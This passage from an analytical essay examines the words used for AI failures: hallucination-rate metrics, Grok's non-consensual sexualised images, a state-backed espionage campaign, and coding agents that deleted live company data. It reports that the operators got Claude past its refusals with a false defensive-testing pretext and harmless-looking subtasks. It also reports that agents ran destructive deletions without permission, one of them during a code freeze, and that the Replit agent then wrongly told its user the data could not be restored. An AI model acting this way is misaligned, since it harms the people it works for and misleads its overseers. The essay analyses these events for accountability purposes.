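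"Error" avoids these problems, and it is enough to describe a person's mistake, such as the one Rivers made in the Air Canada ruling. He listed Moffatt's two fares as $794.98 and $845.38 but gave their total as $1,630.36, which is ten dollars too low and reduced Moffatt's damages by the same amount. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a special case of errors. But "error" covers misspellings and bad arithmetic as well as invented facts. It also has a narrower meaning in Avizienis and colleagues' scheme, which would class a false answer that reaches a customer as a failure rather than an error.

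"Fabrication" is a more specific term. For *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between chatbots' apologies for different mistakes. The paper separates "unfounded fabrication", such as citing an article that does not exist, from "factual error", such as giving an apparently wrong reservation time. The distinction is useful because a user would check the first by searching for the article and the second by looking up the booking. The paper uses "hallucination" only for the invented citation, whereas OpenAI's definition also covers a wrong date. In everyday use, though, "fabrication" implies intent, as when someone fabricates evidence.

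Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend separating what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it. By that standard, "the chatbot gave a false answer" suits almost any incident report, because it makes no claim about perception, memory or attitude. Researchers have tested whether human-like wording changes readers' opinions, but the plainer phrase is more accurate whatever they found.

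### Why models give false answers

None of these words explains why chatbots give false answers. Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, *pretraining*, a model learns to produce text similar to a very large collection of documents. They show that the model would produce some falsehoods even if every document were correct.

Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose that someone mixes true statements from the training data with an equal number of randomly chosen false ones, and uses the model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The model's own rate of producing errors then has a lower limit:

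error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the documents never mention someone's birthday, the model has no pattern to infer it from. Its sorting error on such facts may be close to one half, and the formula then gives an error rate close to one. A related result is that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts.

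The mathematics does not show that hallucinations are inevitable, although Illinois Tech's guide concludes that they are. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would be very poor at imitating human writing, which is what pretraining rewards.

The second stage, *post-training*, could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing therefore scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores none. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points. With a penalty of *c* points, guessing scores better than declining on average only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), or 50 per cent for a penalty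 of one point and 75 per cent for a penalty of three. Vempala (2025) proposed this kind of scoring in a talk with the same title as the paper. He and his co-authors want to change the main tests that companies compete on, because adding a few specialised hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* reads the paper as an attempt to debunk the hallucination metaphor. The paper replaces it with another human comparison, a student bluffing in an exam. That one at least brings other people into view, since examiners decide how to mark and could decide differently. The companies that train models towards those marks also have a choice.

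### One word for several measures

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built a test on this reasoning. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to measure a model's knowledge and whether it declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 open-ended questions that models answer without web search or other tools.

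The firm's "hallucination rate" leaves out every question that the model got right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 70 right and 15 wrong, and declines 15. Its hallucination rate is 15/30, or 50 per cent, because it answered wrongly 15 of the 30 questions it did not get right. But it answered only 15 per cent of all the questions wrongly, and about 18 per cent of the answers it gave were false. If the model then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 15/20, or 75 per cent, although it gives no more false answers than before.

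Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The table combines figures from the firm's current test page and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October. The figures marked "about" can be worked out from the net score the firm also publishes, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

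| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gave fewer false answers, because it answered more questions correctly. The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it lacks the correct one. Judging how far to trust the answers a model gives requires a different figure. A model with little knowledge can also have a low rate. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate of all, 1 per cent.

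These results also count against a strong reading of "bullshit". Gemini 4 Carbon gave more than ten right answers for every wrong one, and when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave none. Whether it answers therefore depends a good deal on how likely it is to be right. Hicks and colleagues could reply that training produced this pattern and that it does not amount to caring about the truth. That is a fair point about the model's psychology, but a user who hears "bullshit" would probably expect much less reliable answers.

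Journalists often misread the measure. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) says that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but also reports that it answers at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly, so false answers can make up no more than about 2.3 per cent of the total. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but gives an older Gemini model 54 per cent accuracy and a rate of 88 per cent, which would add up to 142 per cent. Under the firm's formula, that model was wrong on about 40 per cent of the questions, which fits its published net score of 13. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although the firm had just ranked it second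 to Argon.

Artificial Analysis' own headlines need to be read with similar care. In September, the firm announced that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol, because the hallucination rate had fallen from 92 to 51 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The claim is also roughly right for the number of false answers, since the firm reported no loss of accuracy. If accuracy had fallen sharply, that number could have dropped much less.

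Other tests use the same word for different things. *PhantomBench* (2026) defines hallucination as fluent but factually unsupported content, and tests models on concepts that do not exist. Any description of such a concept must be invented, whereas the correct answer about a rare real concept is often hard to establish. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, that checks each document a model writes against the files it received and gives no credit if there is a material hallucination. This is close to the question Maynez and colleagues asked about news summaries. An airline that wanted to avoid another case like Moffatt's would learn more from checking its chatbot's answers against its own refund policy in this way than from any rate in the table.

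## Sexualised images made with Grok: when a failure is called misuse

Around New Year 2026, the chatbot Grok produced a large number of sexualised pictures of real people. xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), had developed Grok, and the social network X had built it into its service. Both companies, which Elon Musk controls, blamed the users who had asked for the pictures, whereas Air Canada had tried to blame its chatbot for a false answer.

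### What Grok allowed

Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia state lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). On X, a user only had to tag the Grok account and type a request. Many people uploaded photographs of women, and some of children, and asked Grok to undress them.

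The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or about 190 a minute (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). Some 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Not all sexualised images are illegal, since the category can include an adult in a bikini.

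The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) describes a "spicy mode" in Grok that generates explicit content and that xAI used in its marketing. Virginia's lawsuit cites instructions that xAI wrote for Grok and published, which included "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage.

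### What the companies said and changed

At the start of January, X's Safety account warned that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Others also described the events as something users had done to the product. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, for example, wrote in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* that Grok "was being misused". SpaceXSI still gave this account in November 2026, telling reporters that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and should be prosecuted.

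The companies nevertheless changed the product in two steps, which PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* describes. They first limited image generation to paying subscribers. This may have made offenders easier to trace, but Grok would still carry out the same requests, and Virginia argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable". They then announced a block on all users editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

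The block had gaps. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images in Grok's separate app and website. On 9 March, X and xAI wrote to Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online sexual abuse, categorically denying that Grok could still produce them. That day, Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real person, and Grok produced a video of that person in a sexualised setting without checking for consent.

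### What "misuse" claims

Calling these events misuse attributes them to users' deliberate actions. It also suggests that the tool itself worked and that policing users is the way to prevent a repeat.

The claim about intention is true of many users. Someone who uploads a stranger's photograph and asks Grok to remove the clothes intends to get that picture, even if they think of it as a joke.

Whether Grok worked depends on what it was meant to do. It did what its users asked, so "malfunction" would be a poor description. But SpaceXSI says explicit images of real people made without their consent have "no place on X or in Grok". If that was also the standard in December 2025, every such image Grok made was a failure of the product as well as a misuse of it. Grok differs in this respect from a hammer used as a weapon, because nobody expects a hammer to prevent misuse, while xAI says it expects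 Grok to refuse such requests.

Policing users was also a weak remedy by itself. X could suspend accounts and report people to the police, but only after the pictures existed, and it could hardly have kept up with 190 pictures a minute. Blocking the requests had a chance of preventing the harm.

The rival description is *defective design*. Under a widely used American rule, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Virginia alleges that most major AI developers had built their products to prevent sexualised images, which suggests that an alternative existed. xAI's decision to add a block within weeks also suggests this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for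 most of 2025.

Virginia's attorney general alleges that Grok's "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", and that safeguards were removed to attract users to a product that was behind its competitors. In the fault scheme of Avizienis and colleagues, this would be a deliberate bad decision. Grok's published instructions are direct evidence of a permissive policy, but they don't establish the commercial motive. Both Virginia's lawsuit and a similar one from Oregon rely heavily on news reports. The states filed in November 2026 under consumer protection laws, which concern what a company told the public as well as what it built, so a win for them would not necessarily be a ruling that Grok's design was defective.

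In a Dutch court, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for what malicious users do, according to KiprInform's *Dutch court orders xAI and Grok to stop generating nonconsensual undressing images*. The first claim is true of any image generator. Few would call photo-editing software defective because people used it for decades to make fake nudes, but those people had to do the editing themselves. With Grok, a user typed a sentence, xAI's system made the picture, and X showed it to other people.

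### How regulators framed it

None of the regulators treated this as only a user problem. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists the duties at issue, including the duty to manage the risk that people will use the service to commit certain serious offences. The law is therefore written on the assumption that some users will misuse a platform, and compliance depends on what the platform did about it.

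The UK's Online Safety Act covers images that users share with one another, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person. For this reason, Ofcom (2026) said in an update on 3 February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images. Its investigation could therefore cover a picture posted on X but not the same picture kept in the app. The UK's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation that also covers xAI, including whether it built in appropriate safeguards. The UK also tightened the law on users, making it illegal from 6 February to create an intimate image of someone without their consent or to ask for one.

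The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before doing so (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

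California's letter of 16 January ordered xAI to stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" the creation of the images, which implies that the company was an accomplice to somebody else's act. But the letter also ordered xAI to stop "creating" them, which makes the company the author. Both descriptions are reasonable, because users chose the subjects and Grok generated the images.

Offlimits and a victim support organisation sued in the Amsterdam District Court, where xAI argued that liability lay with the users who wrote the prompts. On 26 March the court rejected this argument. It held that xAI, which designed and ran the image generator, was the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it was also liable alongside the users. It ordered xAI to stop making sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and to stop producing child sexual abuse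 material there. It also barred X from offering Grok while the violations continued. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The court's order was a preliminary injunction, so it does not settle who deserves the blame. The court based it partly on evidence about safeguards. xAI had argued that Grok could no longer make child sexual abuse material, but also that it was technically impossible to guarantee this completely. A company could sincerely believe both if it knew of no remaining gap but thought one might be found. The video from 9 March made that position hard to maintain for images of undressed adults.

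The larger investigations have not produced a finding. In October, after X had fixed a separate problem with age checks on pornography, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom promised a further update before the end of the year. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the Commission's investigation as unfinished.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the duties of a *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, cover *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. This is use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider sets the intended purpose, and its advertising counts as evidence of that purpose. A company that advertises explicit pictures therefore can't describe every request for nudity as misuse. Such a request falls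 outside the purpose when the person shown has not consented or is a child.

The original Act used the term mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) brought it into a new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. According to the regulation's preamble, a provider breaks it in either of two situations:

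- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. A *deployer*, which in EU law means a person or organisation using the system professionally, breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

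The ban did not exist in January 2026, but the Grok case is a useful test of it. Nothing in the public record shows that xAI intended Grok to undress people without their consent, so the first situation probably does not apply. The second fits the early weeks well. xAI sold explicit pictures and let people upload photographs, so it could foresee that some users would combine the two, and after the first few days it could see them doing so in public. Users made so many of these images that the outcome was clearly reproducible. If Virginia is right that most major competitors had blocked such requests, Grok's safeguards also fell short of the state of the art.

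The period after the block is harder to judge. The Offlimits video proves that a gap existed but not how often Grok's safeguards failed, and the regulation does not require perfection. But Offlimits needed only one photograph, and under the preamble, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that require no significant technical modification.

Many of the January images would fall outside the ban. For images of adults, it covers only realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It does not cover pictures of people in bikinis or underwear, which xAI's own block was supposed to prevent. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images is therefore far too high as a count of images that would violate the ban.

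### The espionage campaign of 2025

"Misuse" fits more easily in a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in November 2025. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

The human operators chose the targets, built the software that ran Claude as an agent, and approved the main steps. Claude searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote and ran code to exploit them, and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but it published too little technical detail for outsiders to check the figure.

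Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse requests of this kind. The operators got around this by telling Claude that it was working for a security company on legitimate defensive tests, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude's refusals depended on the purpose stated in its instructions, and the operators stated a false one. This describes what happened more literally than saying, as people naturally do, that the operators deceived the model.

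These operators clearly meant to do harm, knew that Anthropic forbade it and worked hard to avoid its safeguards. Anthropic closed their accounts, a remedy that fits the term "misuse". But calling the case misuse leaves out that the model carried out most of the attack and that a safeguard failed. The misuse was also foreseeable to some degree, because claiming to be an authorised tester is a fairly obvious trick. Claude also made errors. It sometimes reported login details that turned out to be useless, and the operators had to check its results.

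Both cases can be called misuse, because people used an AI system for a forbidden purpose. But the term doesn't indicate how much those people had to do, which differed greatly between the two cases.

| | Grok images | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| What people asked for | Sexualised pictures of real people, often openly | Parts of a break-in, under a false pretext |
| What it took | A photograph and a sentence | Custom software, a cover story and chosen targets |
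| What the system did | Made the picture | Most of the hands-on work |
| What should have stopped it | A block on such requests, which came late and had gaps | Refusals, which the pretext got past |
| Who else could have prevented it | xAI and X | Anthropic |

The effort needed to cause a harm is a rough guide to how much the system's design contributed to it. If an ordinary user can cause the harm with a single request, the provider has done little of the work needed to prevent it. If it takes a skilled team and a false identity, the team's actions explain more of the harm. The guide is only rough because others can easily reuse a method that one attacker worked hard to find. Virginia alleges that Grok users openly traded prompts for getting past the limits it did have.

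A more exact description would include both the user's act and the safeguard's failure. The Grok description might read, "Users asked for sexualised pictures of real people, and xAI had released the tool without an effective block on such requests." The description of the espionage campaign might read, "State-backed operators used a false pretext to get Claude to carry out most of a series of break-ins, and its safeguards did not stop them in time."

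## Agents that deleted company data: "rogue agent" or "user error"

In three events between July 2025 and April 2026, AI coding agents deleted live data or systems belonging to the people they were working for. Unlike in the Grok and espionage cases, nobody wanted the harmful result. Many journalists, and one of the victims, said an agent had gone "rogue". Amazon called its own case "user error". People directly involved in each event published statements, so we can compare both labels with what the agents did and what they had permission to do.

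### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an online service in which a customer describes software in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies, spent nine days building an app this way. He declared a "code freeze", meaning the agent must not change anything without permission. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, he and his team gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran a command that wiped the production database, which held the app's live records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

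When Lemkin asked the agent why, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" (Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*). It also told him that nobody could restore the database, but he recovered the data, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces the public exchange on X. Lemkin wrote that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Until then, Replit had used a single database for both development and live data, so an agent working on an app could also reach its customers' records. Masad announced that Replit would separate the two automatically and promised a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change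 anything. SaaStr asked "Our fault?" and answered that it had never expected the two databases to be the same.

Most headlines attributed the deletion to the software. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) repeated as fact the agent's claim that it had "panicked". The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* attributed the deletion to Lemkin instead. The article noted that he had not published his exact prompts, and that Replit's introductory documentation described the restore function he had believed unavailable.

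### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses and sells. In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises the Financial Times's February 2026 report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. According to them, engineers had let Kiro make changes, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" that the service ran in, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

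Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* adds, from the same report, that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. The engineer in this case had unusually broad permissions, and AWS's systems treated Kiro as an extension of that engineer, so the change went through without approval. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards. Both accounts can be true if the two approvals were a default setting that an engineer with enough access could bypass.

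Amazon publicly replied to the newspaper, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem, and stressed that no customer had asked about the interruption. The company did not describe what Kiro had done or deny the deletion. A spokesperson added in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take.

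Amazon also rejected the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving AI. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of Amazon.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, which is for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that authorises one program to give commands to another, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database and its backups, and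 the deletion took nine seconds.

Jer Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He wrote that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data. He restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings were missing.

In Railway's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reported that the company had since recovered all the data, so Crane's fear of permanent loss proved wrong. The post confirms most of the mechanism. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the same command sent through the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway has now added the 48-hour delay to the API.

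Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Railway's Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's design made the broadest one the easiest to choose. The narrower tokens he listed limit where a program can act, for example to one project, but not what it may do there. Only a login system for other companies' apps limits that. Crane may therefore have been right that he could not simply create a token that only managed domains.

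The table sets the three events side by side.

| | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Wiped a live database during a freeze | Deleted and recreated a live environment, according to the Financial Times' sources | Deleted a volume holding the live database and backups |
| What permissions it had | Direct access to live data | The same access as an engineer with broad permissions | A token with access to the whole Railway account |
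| Who granted them | Replit, by using one database for everything | AWS, through a role that it says was misconfigured | Crane created the token and Railway gave it its scope; nobody assigned it to the agent |
| The victim's words | "Goes rogue"; also "a tool, with flaws like every tool" | AWS was itself the victim; one senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" | "A Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure" |
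| The vendor's words | "Unacceptable and should never be possible" | "User error"; "misconfigured access controls" | Railway: "the AI goes rogue", in a comparison with a television series; also "the request was authenticated" |
| The press's words | Tom's Hardware: "gone rogue"; SFist: "panics"; The Stack: Lemkin "managed to delete" it | Gizmodo: "AI-caused outage" | "Rogue AI agent", in a later Tom's Hardware story |

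### What "rogue" gets right and leaves out

Calling an agent "rogue" partly means that it did something the person in charge had forbidden or never requested. This is true of the Replit agent, since Lemkin had banned all changes. It is largely true at PocketOS, where the agent used a token created for a different job to make a deletion nobody had requested. The claim has the least support in Kiro's case. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro fix the problem without supervision, and neither the newspaper's sources nor Amazon described any instruction that Kiro broke.

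The word "rogue" also suggests defiance, for which the evidence is poor. According to the Cursor agent's reply to Crane, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, it misjudged what a command would do, which is different from disregarding its owner's wishes. Abdelwahab likewise wrote that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift.

These explanations are doubtful because the agents generated them afterwards, when asked. The Replit agent that described its "panic" also wrongly told Lemkin his data was gone for good, and wrote that it had destroyed "months of work" when he had been building the app for nine days. Crane presented his agent's reply as a confession to breaking every safety rule it had. But the longest rule in that reply prohibits destructive commands in *git*, a program for tracking versions of code, and the agent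 had sent a request to Railway's API. The deletion clearly violated the rule's purpose, though not its wording. Logs can show which command an agent ran and which instructions it had received, but not whether it panicked.

"Rogue" can also make a missing safeguard sound like one that the agent evaded. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* says the "rogue AI agent bypassed" Railway's delayed deletion, but the API did not delay deletions. The agent sent a valid request, and Railway's system carried it out as it would have for any other program. Abdelwahab's post has the same weakness where it says the agent "skipped past" Railway's protections.

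Elsewhere in the post, he promotes a newer Railway connection that gives agents a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That may be too confident, since an agent can do damage with tools it is supposed to have. But if restricting its tools could prevent the behaviour, then the tools and permissions people had left available were part of the cause. Brinsa (2026) makes this point in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, writing that the rules prohibited the action but the token allowed it.

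Calling an agent "rogue" can still identify the company. Lemkin wrote that "Replit", the name of both the agent and the firm, had gone rogue, and the firm's chief executive replied within days. A headline that refers only to a "rogue AI agent" does not identify the company.

### What "user error" gets right and leaves out

Amazon had good reason to point to access controls. If the engineer's role had been narrower, or if a second person had reviewed the change, Kiro probably could not have deleted the environment. In Avizienis and colleagues' terms, the misconfigured role was a dormant fault, and Kiro's command activated it.

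So the role was one cause of the interruption, and Kiro's choice of command was another. Amazon argued that any tool or person could have caused the same problem, but this shows only that the problem was possible without Kiro. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but in this case none did. To decide whether Kiro made the interruption more likely, we would need to know how often Kiro deletes a live environment to solve a problem and how often engineers with the same access do, but Amazon published neither figure.

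According to Gizmodo, the company also described the event as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The two are hard to separate. An engineer can read every command in an ordinary script before giving it broad access, but an agent chooses its commands as it runs, so the risk of giving it the same access is harder to predict. Letting Kiro inherit an engineer's full permissions was also a decision about how to run an agent, which the term "user error" leaves out.

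Calling a failure "user error" usually shifts responsibility from a product's maker to its customer. That could not happen here, because Amazon built Kiro, ran the service and employed the engineers. The phrase did protect Kiro's reputation, though. GeekWire noted that Amazon sells such agents to AWS customers, which made a story about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome. Amazon named no engineer, so this is at most a mild case of the moral crumple zone.

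Some coverage of PocketOS also blamed the user. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* dates the failure to when the company let the agent operate with production-level access. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code, now with agentic AI* blames in part "a decision to give an artificial intelligence agent access to production code". Crane describes no such decision. He had left a token in a file the agent could read, and he did not know what the token could do.

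There are better arguments for user error at PocketOS. Storing a working token in a project file is risky whatever its scope. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, as Crane acknowledged, yet his newest separate copy was three months old. Lemkin could have looked up the restore function instead of believing the agent, and he told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time. These lapses mostly affected how bad the loss was or seemed, and they do not explain why an agent ran a deletion that nobody had requested.

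All three host companies responded by changing what an agent could reach or how quickly a deletion took effect. Replit separated its databases, AWS required peer review, and Railway delayed deletions. These fixes do not rule out the models' behaviour as a cause. Leveson observed that investigators looking for a root cause tend to stop at something they can correct, and a company can change a permission in days. Crane argued, more usefully, that written instructions to a model are only advice, so the systems that receive its commands have to enforce the limits.

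### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The dispute over these words reached a US regulator in September 2026. By then the best-known "rogue" agents were models that had broken into outside companies' systems during tests that summer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) used the word in its headline but traced several of the breaches to unintended openings such as a configuration error.

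Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. According to Brinsa, he promised at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" while he was chairman. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson said if a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He considered human-like language about agents an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told.

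That last claim does not describe every agent. Lemkin told the Replit agent to change nothing, and nobody told the Cursor agent to delete a volume. Brinsa makes this point about PocketOS, but notes that the agent still depended on access that people had made available. Ferguson's conclusion can hold without the claim. When a tool does the opposite of what its user wants, people normally question its maker. If a car accelerates without the driver asking it to, for example, they do not excuse the carmaker.

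It is harder to say which company should be held responsible. Anthropic trained the model that deleted PocketOS's data, Cursor built the agent around it, Railway accepted the command, and PocketOS stored the token. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. Brinsa argues that the term "developer" is too imprecise to settle liability in such cases, because several firms may each control part of what an agent does.

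Ferguson's record suggests he would not hold a developer liable for everything its product does. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a company should not be liable merely because others could use its product to deceive people. The company would have to know, or have reason to know, that a customer was going to use the product to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. On the day of his dissent, however, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do.

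A similar case about coding agents would compare a company's advertising with its product. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. Whether that promise was deceptive would depend on its full wording and on whether PocketOS had the guardrails switched on.

On 30 September, a senior FTC official said that the agency would demand information and compel testimony from executives at leading AI developers. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* names Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that both companies have used to investigate security incidents. The newspaper calls the inquiry the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling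 of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

Ferguson wants to use existing powers before Congress considers new ones, though his remarks are not a legal rule and an inquiry does not establish that any company broke the law. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and has done so against companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such records would also help establish what happened in the three deletions, where the public has Lemkin's screenshots without his full prompts, and conflicting accounts from Amazon and anonymous employees.

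### Why hacking law may not reach the company

Ferguson's principle that companies answer for their agents is harder to apply under the laws against hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators. But he testified at a US Senate hearing entitled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to what agents do. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer.

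Suppose a company tells an agent to break into a practice server, and the agent breaks into a stranger's server instead. The company intended the agent to attack something, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a person intended to access the stranger's server, and the company could answer that nobody did. Attributing the intention to the agent would not help the prosecutor, because the state cannot prosecute an AI system.

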